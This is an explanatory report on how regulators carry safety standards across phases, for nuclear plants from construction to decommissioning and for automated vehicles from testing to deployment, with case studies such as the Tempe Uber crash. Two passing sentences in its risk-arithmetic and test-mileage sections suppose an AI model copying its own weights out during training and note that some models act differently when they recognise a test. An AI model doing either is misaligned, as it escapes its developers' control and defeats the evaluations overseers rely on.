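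## Nuclear power: building, running, shutting down and dismantling a plant

The FDA's detailed requirements for a drug grow as more people take it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, applies its quality standard years before a plant holds any fuel and keeps its emergency rules in force after the reactor closes. It also has a less strict drug-testing rule for construction workers and allows short periods of higher risk while a plant is running.

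Many of these rules may soon change. In May 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), the agency plans to publish final rules on security in January 2027, reactor licensing in February and decommissioning in March. Until then, the existing rules bind licensees.

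### One quality standard for building and operation

The NRC's quality-assurance rules are in Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, the part of the federal code on licensing reactors. Its 18 criteria, in force since 1970, cover areas such as design control, purchasing, inspection, testing, corrective action and records. They apply to the structures, systems and components that prevent accidents or limit their consequences. *Quality Assurance Program Requirements (Design and Construction)* (1985), an NRC regulatory guide, describes Appendix B as covering the design, construction and operation of this equipment, and all activities that affect its safety functions.

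Quality assurance has this wide scope because it is defined as the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that a component "will perform satisfactorily in service". Service begins only when the plant runs, so a welder working on construction already has a goal that belongs to the operating phase.

The criteria stay the same from phase to phase, but the measures and evidence change. The criterion on testing, for example, covers proof tests before installation, tests of finished systems before start-up, and tests during operation. eCFR's *Part 50—Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* (2026) requires an applicant for a construction permit to describe its quality programme for design, fabrication, construction and testing. An applicant for an operating licence must describe the managerial and administrative controls that will keep operation safe.

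The main reason to cover both phases is that later tests may not catch latent defects. Once builders have poured concrete around a pipe, nobody can easily inspect the weld inside. A support that protects equipment in an earthquake may not be needed for decades, and then it has to work the first time. Appendix B also requires records, because an engineer replacing a valve twenty years later needs to know the original's alloy and which calculations it had to satisfy.

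Under a companion rule, 10 CFR Part 21, a supplier that discovers a defect in a safety-related part must report it if the defect could create a substantial safety hazard. This applies even if the part is already in a running plant.

### Five troubled construction projects

In the early 1980s Congress asked the NRC to find out why quality had failed so badly at some plants under construction. The projects that prompted the request were Marble Hill in Indiana, Midland in Michigan, Zimmer in Ohio, South Texas, and Diablo Canyon in California. Altman, Ankrum and Brach (1984) looked for the underlying causes and for the reasons that owners had found and fixed the problems so late, in *Improving Quality and the Assurance of Quality in the Design and Construction*, better known as NUREG-1055.

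At Marble Hill, contractors had left voids in the concrete. At Midland, the building for the emergency diesel generators sank into poorly compacted soil. Diablo Canyon had a design error. In September 1981, days after the NRC licensed Unit 1 for low-power operation, the owner discovered that engineers had used the wrong diagram to calculate the earthquake loads on some of its supports. The plant's two units were mirror images, and the engineers had mixed them up. The NRC suspended the licence that November. Start-up tests would probably not have revealed the mistake, because an under-designed support can still hold up a pipe when there is no earthquake.

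Altman and colleagues traced the root cause to management. Some utilities failed to run a system that controlled every part of the project, partly because their teams had little experience of building reactors. NRC's *Regulations, Standard Review Plan, SECY Paper, and NUREG-1055 Regarding Quality Assurance* summarises the finding in the same way. Altman and colleagues also faulted their own agency for not properly checking whether applicants could manage such a project.

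These cases support applying quality rules during construction, but they also show how little the rules achieve on their own. Appendix B was in force at all five projects while the problems developed. The owners had written quality programmes, but some lacked the skill or the will to make them work. A regulator that extends a standard to an earlier phase therefore also needs a way to judge whether the responsible party can meet it in that phase.

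The evidence for harm is indirect. The defects were found before any of the five plants had run at full power, so there are no accidents to count. The owners suffered expense and delay, and in 1984 they abandoned Marble Hill, Midland and Zimmer as nuclear plants. We also can't infer from five projects with known defects how many faults remained hidden in plants that seemed sound.

### Lighter rules for repeat plants

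In July 2026 the NRC proposed Appendix T, a voluntary alternative to Appendix B. According to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, many suppliers outside the nuclear industry are unfamiliar with Appendix B, which is specific to the United States, and applicants have trouble buying from them. Appendix T would draw on an international standard for nuclear suppliers and set stricter requirements for components that matter more to safety.

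Only repeat plants would qualify. The applicant would have to identify a first plant of the same design that someone has already built and operated at commercial scale. The new plant could not differ from that one in the classification, design, or method of manufacture, construction or operation of the equipment covered. The NRC might then stop overseeing some suppliers, because its inspectors would already have checked the design and manufacturing methods during the first project.

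This uses evidence from one plant's construction and operation to support the construction of another. That evidence is persuasive about design errors, since a second plant built from the same drawings will share the first one's design strengths and weaknesses, but it is much less persuasive about workmanship. A supplier that made good welds for the first plant can make a bad one for the second, and only a check on that weld will reveal it. A proven design also doesn't fix weak management, on which Altman and colleagues put most of the blame. Appendix T would still require the applicant to inspect and test what it buys and to arrange independent assessments of its programme. But if the NRC stops visiting suppliers, it will rely more on applicants to catch problems, as they failed to do in the 1980s.

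The July proposal also uses latent defects to decide what counts as construction. Companies would need the NRC's permission only to build structures and equipment whose construction can affect their ability to perform a safety-significant function. An applicant could start some of this work under a general licence once the NRC has accepted its application for review. This is a sound way to narrow a rule, because the NRC keeps control over work that could leave a fault for a later operator. But such work is hard to recognise in advance. At Midland the fault was in the soil, and a hasty engineer might mistake earthworks for ordinary site preparation.

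In October 2026 the NRC finalised a related rule on evidence from demonstration reactors, which developers build under the Department of Energy or the Department of War. According to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*, developers can reuse analyses and test data from these reactors in an application for a commercial plant, but they must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.

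FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reported that critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared the change would let applicants bypass independent civilian review. Commenters also pointed out that demonstration reactors may have different risk thresholds and containment. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently and that the underlying requirements had not changed. The reply is right about the text of the rule, but whether reviewers will catch a difference that an applicant overlooked depends on their experience. FedScoop also quoted an NRC commissioner who told Congress in May that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced" people.

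### Permission to load fuel

Under the older licensing route, a company first obtains a permit to build a plant and later a licence to operate it. The newer route, in 10 CFR Part 52, combines the two in one licence that the NRC issues before most of the construction. This saves a second full review, but the company then holds a licence to operate a plant that has not yet been built. Under section 52.103(g), eCFR's *Part 52—Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals for Nuclear Power Plants* bars the company from operating the plant until the NRC finds that it meets the acceptance criteria in the licence. Because the NRC treats loading fuel as the start of operation, it must make this finding before any fuel goes into the reactor.

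The licence sets out the criteria the plant must meet and the inspections, tests and analyses that will show whether it meets them. A criterion might be that a pump delivers a stated flow, or that a wall has the thickness shown in the design. As construction proceeds, the company completes each item and notifies the NRC, whose inspectors check a selection of the work directly. Members of the public can request a hearing before fuel loading, but they have to argue that the plant does not or will not meet the criteria. They cannot normally argue that the design itself was inadequate.

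Vogtle Unit 3 in Georgia was the first plant to go through this process. The company completed 398 items, the NRC made its finding in August 2022, and workers began loading fuel that October. Earlier, in 2021, NRC inspectors found that the company had not properly separated safety-related electrical cables from other cables, so a single fire or fault might have disabled both. A functional test could easily have missed this, because cables that run too close together still carry current.

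Once the NRC has made the finding, the acceptance criteria are no longer requirements in their own right. Under the 2016 text of the licence conditions published by govinfo (2016), the US government's document service, a combined licence makes the quality programme binding even before the finding. Other conditions apply only afterwards, including the rules that a licensed operator must be at the controls and that the owner must insure against damage on the site. The same document therefore contains some standards that end at the boundary between phases, some that start there and some that apply in both phases.

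The method depends on knowing in advance what a finished plant should look like. It checks the plant against the design and leaves errors in the design to earlier reviews. An AI developer would find it hard to write a comparable list before training because it cannot specify the model's abilities the way an engineer specifies a pump's flow rate.

The NRC now also wants to allow some operating questions to be reviewed earlier. Under the July 2026 proposal, a company that makes reactors in a factory could submit operating programmes for approval with its manufacturing application. The companies that later run the reactors could then adopt those programmes without a separate review for each site. The drawback is that the people writing the programmes may have no experience of running that reactor.

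### Fitness for duty on a construction site

The NRC's fitness-for-duty rules, in 10 CFR Part 26, are meant to keep people who are drunk, drugged or exhausted away from work that affects safety. The agency first issued them in 1989, mainly for operating plants. In 2008, as utilities were preparing to build reactors again, it added Subpart K, a separate programme for construction.

Subpart K covers people who build safety- or security-related equipment at the site of a future plant, and those who direct that work. Their employer must test them for drugs and alcohol before they start, after certain accidents, and when someone has good reason to suspect impairment. For everyday supervision, the employer can either combine random testing with behavioural observation or appoint people to monitor the workers' fitness. It can also put everyone on the full programme for operating plants.

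Quality inspectors, supervisors of safety-related construction and security staff on the site come under nearly all the rules for an operating plant, rather than the lighter version. The main exception is the subpart on fatigue, which limits working hours and does not apply to construction.

The NRC reasoned that an impaired worker cannot cause a reactor accident before fuel arrives, so a programme designed for control-room operators would be out of proportion. But a worker can make a bad weld that inspectors miss, leaving a hazard for the people who later run the plant. The NRC therefore kept the programme's goal, relaxed its measures, and limited the rule to equipment that matters for safety or security. It held inspectors to a stricter standard because their job is to catch other people's mistakes.

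The treatment of fatigue fits this reasoning less well, because a tired welder can leave a latent defect just as a drunk one can. The best argument for leaving welders out of the hour limits is that someone usually checks a weld afterwards, while nobody checks a reactor operator's action before it takes effect. That doesn't explain why the limits also leave out quality inspectors, since there may be no later check to catch a crack that a tired inspector misses.

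The NRC proposed changes to Part 26 in June 2026. *NRC public meetings shed light on proposed rules* (2026), an article in the American Nuclear Society's magazine *Nuclear News*, reports that the changes include fewer random tests for most licensee employees, refresher training every two years instead of every year, wider use of saliva tests, and an end to the annual reports on fatigue. The changes would narrow the gap between operating plants and construction sites by relaxing the rules for operation.

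### A yearly limit and a three-day job

Some safety standards set a yearly limit, which a regulator has to convert before applying it to a phase lasting days or weeks. Nuclear plant owners routinely make this kind of conversion. They often take a pump or generator out of service for maintenance while the reactor is running, which leaves fewer backups if something else fails. The NRC's maintenance rule, 10 CFR 50.65, requires them to assess and manage the added risk before starting the work.

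Engineers measure this risk with the core-damage frequency, the estimated number of accidents per year that would badly damage the reactor's fuel. They calculate the added probability of core damage by multiplying the rise in this frequency by the fraction of a year it lasts.

Suppose a plant normally has a core-damage frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or one in 50,000. While a generator is out of service for a three-day repair, the frequency rises to 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year, or one in 2,000.

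- The rise is 5 × 10⁻⁴ − 2 × 10⁻⁵ = 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ a year.
- Three days are 3/365 of a year, or about 0.0082.
- The added probability is 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.0082, or about 4 × 10⁻⁶.

The repair therefore adds about a four-in-a-million chance of core damage. NUMARC 93-01, the industry's NRC-endorsed guidance on the maintenance rule, sorts such results into three bands. It has a parallel scale for a large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before people nearby have time to leave.

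| Added probability of core damage | Added probability of a large early release | What the guidance recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | Do not normally enter this state voluntarily |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Consider factors the numbers leave out, and take steps to manage the risk |
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ | Use normal work controls |

The example is in the middle band, so the plant could go ahead if it took precautions, such as postponing other work on backup power. The job would stay in the lowest band if the crew finished within about 18 hours, and would reach the highest after about seven and a half days.

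Multiplying by time makes almost any danger look small if it is brief enough. An hour at a core-damage frequency of one in 100 a year adds only about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, barely enough to leave the lowest band. NUMARC 93-01 therefore also warns owners to think carefully before voluntarily entering any state whose core-damage frequency is above 10⁻³ a year, however short the job.

Small additions also accumulate, so a limit on each job needs to be paired with a limit on the total. If the plant did the three-day job 20 times a year, the added probability would be about 8 × 10⁻⁵, four times its normal annual risk.

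Developers could use the same arithmetic to apply a yearly limit to an AI training run. Buhl and colleagues set a limit of one in ten million per year for their imaginary model, and a two-month run at that rate would use up about one-sixth of it. But the calculation assumes that the danger ends when the period ends, as it does when a generator goes back into service. If a model copied its weights to an outside computer during the run, the danger would continue afterward. Nuclear engineers also have decades of data on how often pumps and generators fail, while AI developers have nothing comparable for estimating a yearly rate.

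### Emergency planning after shutdown

When a reactor closes for good, its owner certifies to the NRC that the reactor has stopped operating and that the fuel is out of the reactor vessel. The licence then no longer allows the owner to run the reactor or put fuel back in. But the owner still holds a Part 50 licence, and the emergency-planning rules apply to it whether or not the reactor is running. Until the NRC grants an exemption, the owner must keep up emergency arrangements designed for a reactor at full power, including plans to protect people within about ten miles.

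The exemption depends on the condition of the fuel. Spent fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown as its radioactive atoms decay, so workers cool it in a pool of water. At shutdown, the fuel gives off about 7% of the reactor's full power as heat. This falls below half a percent within a day and keeps falling for years. Some of the most dangerous radioactive substances also decay quickly. The amount of iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid, halves every eight days, so practically none remains after ten months.

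At this stage, regulators are mainly concerned that the pool could lose its water and the fuel could heat up until its zirconium cladding caught fire. To obtain an exemption, owners have typically shown that even with no cooling, the fuel would take at least ten hours to reach 900°C, the temperature at which the NRC assumes such a fire could begin. In that time, staff could refill or spray the pool, and if they failed, local authorities could evacuate people without a plan written specially for the plant. Owners also show that the other accidents still possible would not expose people beyond the site boundary to doses that call for protective action.

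Vermont Yankee closed permanently at the end of December 2014, but it kept the emergency planning of an operating plant for more than 15 months, until its exemption took effect in April 2016.

This default sensibly puts the burden of proof on the owner, who knows the fuel's history and has the money to analyse it. If the rules lapsed automatically at shutdown, the NRC or the neighbours would have to show that some danger remained. Keeping the rules in force is also less wasteful than it can look, because the fuel is still hot during the first months and the plant's hazard is closer to that of an operating reactor than people might expect.

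Critics of the exemptions point out that decay removes only part of the hazard. Caesium-137, which can make land uninhabitable, has a half-life of about 30 years, so about 98% of it remains after ten months. The main change in that time is that an accident would develop more slowly. In a 2001 study, the NRC could not rule out a zirconium fire even many years after shutdown, although it judged the risk to be low. The exemption therefore depends on staff being able to reach the pool and act within ten hours, which an attack or a severe earthquake might prevent.

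Owners have had to apply for these exemptions one plant at a time. In March 2022 the NRC proposed a rule that would have replaced most of the applications with four fixed steps.

| Condition of the plant | Emergency planning under the 2022 proposal |
|---|---|
| Reactor closed, fuel out of the vessel | Close to the operating plan, with some reductions |
| Fuel has cooled for 10 months (boiling-water reactors) or 16 months (pressurised-water reactors) | Plan for the site, with no special plan for the surrounding area |
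| All fuel in dry storage casks | Smaller plan for the storage area |
| No fuel left on the site | No radiological emergency plan |

The waiting times differ because the two types of fuel take different amounts of time to cool. The owner could also have used a shorter period if its own analysis supported one. The steps kept the reasoning behind the exemptions but replaced case-by-case demonstrations with a trigger that anyone can check on a calendar.

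The NRC's staff sent the commissioners a final version in 2024, but it had not taken effect when the executive order of May 2025 set off the wider rewrite. The agency has since returned to decommissioning in several proposals. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) reported that one from September 2026 would clarify the requirements for decommissioning, including how owners may use the money they have set aside for it. The July proposal would let some new types of reactor set aside less than the current minimum. The June proposal on security would reduce the need for exemptions at sites that store spent fuel.

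Another September proposal concerns the time allowed for dismantling. An owner normally has 60 years from shutdown to finish, so it can wait about 50 years before starting. Cobalt-60, a major source of radiation in old steelwork, halves roughly every five years, so less than a five-hundredth remains after 50 years and the dismantlers receive far smaller doses. ANS's *NRC proposes rule for decommissioning timelines, groundwater protection* reported that industry would save $5,920 for each decommissioning exemption request that the new rule made unnecessary. That is trivial compared with the cost of dismantling a reactor, so the change has to be justified by its effect on safety and planning.

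A plant can also return to an earlier phase. Palisades in Michigan closed in May 2022, and its owner certified that it would not run again. A later owner decided to restart it, and in August 2025 the plant returned to its operating licence conditions with the NRC's approval. The emergency-planning requirements for an operating plant also applied again, since an exemption based on the state of the fuel is not justified once there is fresh fuel to load.

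### Staged safety cases in the United Kingdom

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) handles the move between phases differently. A standard condition in its site licences requires the licensee to produce safety cases for design, construction, manufacture, commissioning, operation and decommissioning. Under ONR's assessment principles, each case should also show that the licensee controls the hazard during that phase, and should take account of what earlier phases have left behind and what later ones will need.

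For a new power station, the licensee typically writes a preliminary safety report on the design, followed by reports before construction, before commissioning and before operation. The report before construction has to show that a plant built to the design could operate safely and that the builders can deliver it. By commissioning, the licensee knows how the plant was built and has to explain why any departures from the drawings are acceptable. Before operation, the licensee adds the test results and shows that the operating limits and procedures keep the plant within the conditions covered by the safety analysis. ONR can require the licensee to get its consent before moving on to the next stage.

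Evidence carries over from one report to the next, but the licensee must argue again that it is sufficient. For example, a calculation of how a pipe behaves in an earthquake may appear in every report. It supports a claim about a drawing in the early reports, but later it supports a claim about the installed pipe, which the licensee must back up with inspection records. Under the American combined licence, the regulator decides early whether the design is adequate and then checks whether the plant matches it. The British approach gives the regulator more opportunities to reconsider the design, but it involves more paperwork and less certainty for the company paying for the plant.

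People can rewrite a safety case without reconsidering the risks. In 2006 a fire destroyed a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the team preparing the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because the type had flown for more than 30 years. They had treated the job largely as documentation and missed a serious fire hazard dating from the aircraft's design or later modification. Anyone who asks for a new safety case at each phase, for a reactor or an AI training run, also needs reviewers who are prepared to reject it.

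ONR is also more cautious than NUMARC 93-01 about arguments from short duration. Its principles call for adequate control of radiological hazards at all times, so a licensee cannot justify a dangerous period merely because it is short. But dismantling sometimes requires a dangerous period. At Sellafield, in north-west England, workers are removing waste from ponds and silos that date from the early decades of the British nuclear programme. Emptying an old silo raises the risk for a time, but leaving the waste in a deteriorating building would raise it for much longer. A rule that forbade any increase above the silo's present risk would prevent the waste from being removed. ONR accepts the temporary increase if the licensee shows that it has reduced the danger of the work as far as is reasonably practicable.

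## Automated vehicles: road testing and driverless service

Unlike reactor builders, companies that develop automated vehicles test them on public roads, where an unfinished system can kill a pedestrian as easily as a finished one. The people at risk, unlike volunteers in a drug trial, have not agreed to take part.

An automated driving system consists of the sensors, computers and software that steer, brake and accelerate a vehicle without a human driver. Its developer defines an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and times of day in which the system is supposed to work. A robotaxi's domain might be the surface streets of one city in all weather except heavy fog.

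### California's three permissions

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing with nobody in the driver's seat, and deployment, its term for operating on public roads outside a testing programme. According to PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018), the rules for testing with a driver took effect in September 2014, and those for driverless testing and public use in April 2018.

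California approved a comprehensive update to its autonomous vehicle regulations on April 28, 2026. Manufacturers must test with a safety driver and then without one before they apply for commercial deployment, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The table shows the main requirements for a driverless car or robotaxi, taken from the DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, which covers testing, and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

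| | Testing with a safety driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier testing | Controlled conditions that imitate the intended domain | 50,000 miles on public roads with a safety driver | 50,000 miles on public roads without one |
| Human backup | Trained driver in the seat | Remote staff | Remote staff |
| Passengers from the public | Only if they ride free | Only if they ride free | May pay, if the company has any other permits it needs |
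| Length of permit | Two years | Two years | Until the DMV withdraws it or the company gives it up |

The safety goal is the same in all three phases. The DMV can refuse a permit for testing or deployment if it finds "an unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The company must also describe a safety case in each phase. The rules list 14 topics for the safety case, and ten apply in every phase. The other four are the operational design domain, remote operations, dealings with first responders, and misuse by passengers. These apply only once driverless testing begins, mostly because a safety driver can handle them in person.

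Some measures also carry over unchanged. Under the California DMV deployment rules, remote staff need the same training and qualifications as in testing. In every phase, a company must order its cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an emergency official's electronic message, because fire crews need clear streets regardless of which permit a car has.

For trucks and other vehicles over 10,000 pounds, which California previously excluded, each threshold rises to 500,000 miles. Companies can drive up to 400,000 of each 500,000 miles in other states if they supply the reports that California requires. Inside Global Tech says a heavy vehicle needs a total of one million test miles before driverless deployment, including 200,000 in California.

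Popa's *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (2026) reports that the developers Aurora and Kodiak received the first truck-testing permits in August, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the truck rules repealed. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that robotaxi companies must still meet separate requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission.

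Most of this depends on a company accepting that it is testing an autonomous vehicle. In December 2016 Uber put 16 cars on the streets of San Francisco without a testing permit, arguing that they did not count as autonomous because a person had to monitor them. California's DMV revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber took them to Arizona, which did not require a permit. A company can still move its testing out of California. FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* counts at least 26 other states with less prescriptive rules.

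### The death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, and one operator sat behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the vehicle's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

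| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle, at first a stationary one |
| 1.5 | It classified her as "other" again, partly in the SUV's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle fully in the lane and recognised that a collision was imminent |
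| 0.2 | The SUV began to slow down and an alarm sounded |
| 0.02 | The operator took hold of the steering wheel |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in time, 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour and was more than 100 metres away. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it kept treating a person steadily crossing the road as a new object. Uber had not designed the system to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, and it never identified her as a pedestrian, according to Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*.

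The SUV did not brake at 1.2 seconds because Uber had programmed a one-second delay. The system produced false alarms, and braking hard for a plastic bag may cause a crash behind the car. During the delay, the software checked whether the hazard was real while the operator had a chance to take over. It then braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, which did little to reduce the force of the impact. The SUV was still travelling at 39 miles an hour when it hit her.

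Volvo had also fitted the SUV with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber disabled both whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber said that Volvo had designed the car for a human driver and that the two systems were incompatible at the time. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

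Volvo had a stake in that result, and simulations are weaker evidence than a real test. But Uber later changed the frequency of its radars so that both systems could run together, which suggests it could have solved the problem before the crash. The safeguard Volvo had built for ordinary customers was suitable for a test vehicle too, after some engineering work, but Uber had dropped it and relied on the operator.

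The operator was a poor substitute because she was streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the drive looking down. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and did not look up until about one second before it. The Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

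The Board also held Uber responsible for relying on her attention without doing enough to maintain it. People who watch a machine that nearly always works tend to stop watching closely, a problem called automation complacency. According to Fortune (2019), Uber had cut its crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash, and the unit running the tests had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. A camera recorded the operators, but managers rarely looked at the footage. The software warned the operator only when it was too late to act.

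Arizona's oversight was another contributing factor. The state did not ask companies to explain how they would keep test operators attentive, and no expert reviewed their plans. The Board recommended that Arizona require companies to submit these plans in an application. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, had invited developers to publish voluntary assessments of their own safety. The Board recommended that NHTSA make submitting an assessment compulsory for anyone testing an unfinished system on public roads (NHTSA, 2020).

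In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, whether the vehicle was in testing or in service. The order helps regulators learn from crashes, but it doesn't require companies to submit a plan for review before the first test.

California's 2026 rules go further than Arizona's did, but they don't fully address what went wrong in Tempe. Under the California DMV testing rules, a safety driver needs a clean record and training in defensive driving, and must either stay aware of the situation or actively monitor the vehicle. The sections on test drivers do not require a second person in the car or a camera that checks where the driver is looking. None of the 14 safety-case topics specifically covers keeping the driver attentive, although one covers the interface between people and the vehicle. A manufacturer could therefore meet the rules on paper with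 a single driver whose attention lapses, unless the DMV's reviewers asked how the company would detect the lapse.

### Cruise goes back a phase

By autumn 2023, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running a paid driverless taxi service in San Francisco. On October 2 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but ran over her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

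On October 24 the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, but left its permit for testing with a safety driver in place. Cruise could therefore keep developing the same software on the same streets, as long as someone sat behind the wheel.

The technical failure is a good reason to draw the line there. Pulling out of traffic is a sensible safeguard for a car with no driver, and the current deployment rules call for it where practicable. It did harm in this case because the software did not recognise that someone was under the car. A safety driver would probably have known and kept the car still, so putting a driver back in the car addressed that hazard.

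As a second reason, the DMV accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. Officials said Cruise had not shown them the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this. A law firm it hired later found that employees had tried to play the whole video, but a poor internet connection had interfered and nobody had described the dragging aloud. If a regulator cannot rely on a company's account of a crash, a safety driver only partly solves the problem. Testing with a driver also depends on the company to supervise its staff honestly and well, as Uber's case had shown.

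Cruise soon paused all its driving on public roads, including with safety drivers. It resumed some supervised driving in 2024, but General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, before Cruise had regained its driverless permits in California. The case therefore shows how a regulator can return a system to an earlier phase, but not what evidence would have been enough for it to advance again.

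Under the 2026 rules, the California DMV can scale back a deployed service by reducing the number of vehicles, the area or the hours, or by requiring a test driver or support person in each vehicle. To have a restriction lifted, the company must submit data showing how it has dealt with the deficiency that led to it. To keep a permit for driverless testing, a company must also hold a valid permit for testing with a driver, but it can lose the driverless permit and keep the other.

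Regulators can act on a warning more easily when they have an option between full service and a complete ban. Without one, they might hesitate to intervene over a fault that a safety driver could manage. A ban would also stop the supervised testing that the company needs to repair the fault.

### How many miles are enough

Suppose a company wants to show that its vehicles fail no more often than some rate *r* per mile. If they fail at exactly that rate, the chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is about *e*^(−*rn*). For 95% confidence, the company needs enough miles to bring this chance down to 5%:

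- *e*^(−*rn*) = 0.05
- *rn* = ln 20, or about 3
- *n* = 3/*r*, approximately.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, applied this to road deaths. The US rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

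A single death raises the multiplier from 3 to about 4.7, so the company needs roughly 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock estimate that a system with a death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers would need 11 billion miles to show the improvement.

The same formula shows how little California's thresholds can establish by themselves.

| Miles without a failure | Highest failure rate that 95% confidence allows |
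|---|---|
| 25,000 | One per 8,300 miles |
| 50,000 | One per 17,000 miles |
| 500,000 | One per 167,000 miles |
| 275 million | One per 92 million miles |

By Kalra and Paddock's figures, human drivers had a reported crash about once every 526,000 miles. A robotaxi could therefore complete its 50,000 test miles without a crash and still crash 30 times as often as human drivers. The mileage requirement is a reasonable check for gross faults, and it gives the manufacturer time to discover unforeseen situations. But most of the argument that the vehicle is safe has to come from other parts of the safety case, such as simulations, closed-track tests and analysis of what happens when a component breaks.

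The calculation also assumes that every mile is representative of later service. Miles on wide, sunny roads in Phoenix are poor evidence of how a car will perform in San Francisco fog. A software update can remove one fault and introduce another, so miles driven with the old version are weaker evidence after the update. Even with the same roads and software, a larger fleet can create problems that a small one never had, such as several cars blocking the same junction.

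Another weakness of miles with a safety driver is that the driver may have prevented crashes by taking over whenever the car seemed about to make a mistake. Engineers can replay these moments in simulation to estimate what the car would have done, but the estimate depends on how well they simulate the other people on the road. California's requirement for driverless miles before deployment therefore makes sense, even though the number is small. Cars are at least unlikely to drive more carefully because they are being tested, whereas some AI models behave differently when they appear to recognise a test.

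### What service records can show

A company running a large service collects miles much faster than any test programme could. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues compared human drivers with cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. The comparison covered 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without anyone behind the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to the end of January 2025.

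Kusano and colleagues took Waymo's crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires and compared them with human crash rates for the same kinds of vehicle and road in the same places. They counted crashes regardless of fault and calculated separate rates for crashes with any reported injury, an airbag deployment, or a suspected serious injury or death. Waymo's rate was lower on all three measures, and the differences were statistically significant. The biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer crashes with injuries (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

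The study divided crashes into 11 types and found none in which Waymo was significantly worse than human drivers. This is stronger evidence than 50,000 test miles could provide, because it comes from the service itself, with nobody ready to take over. The study also covers injuries, which are frequent enough among human drivers for 56.7 million miles to allow a useful comparison.

The mileage is still too small to compare deaths alone. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would be involved in about 0.6 deaths over that distance, and in none more than half the time. Waymo had reported 127 million driverless miles by September 2025, still less than half of the 275 million.

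The comparison has other limits. Most of its authors worked for Waymo, although the crash reports are public and others can check them. Companies must report even minor crashes by automated cars, while people often don't report theirs, so researchers have to estimate how many human crashes are missing. If that estimate is too high, the automated cars look safer than they are. The human figures also include drunk and exhausted drivers. Including them is fair when a city is deciding whether robotaxis would reduce injuries, but the comparison doesn't show that robotaxis drive as well as a careful, sober person.

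An average crash rate can miss serious safety problems, as two events at the end of 2025 showed. In Austin, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with their warning lights flashing, and Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars that December. The cars had broken a rule meant to protect children, but the violations would barely affect a count of injuries unless a car hit a child. Later that month, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights. Many of Waymo's cars sent requests to remote staff to confirm what to do, and some stopped in the road because staff could not keep up. Testing a single car at a disabled traffic light would not have revealed that problem.

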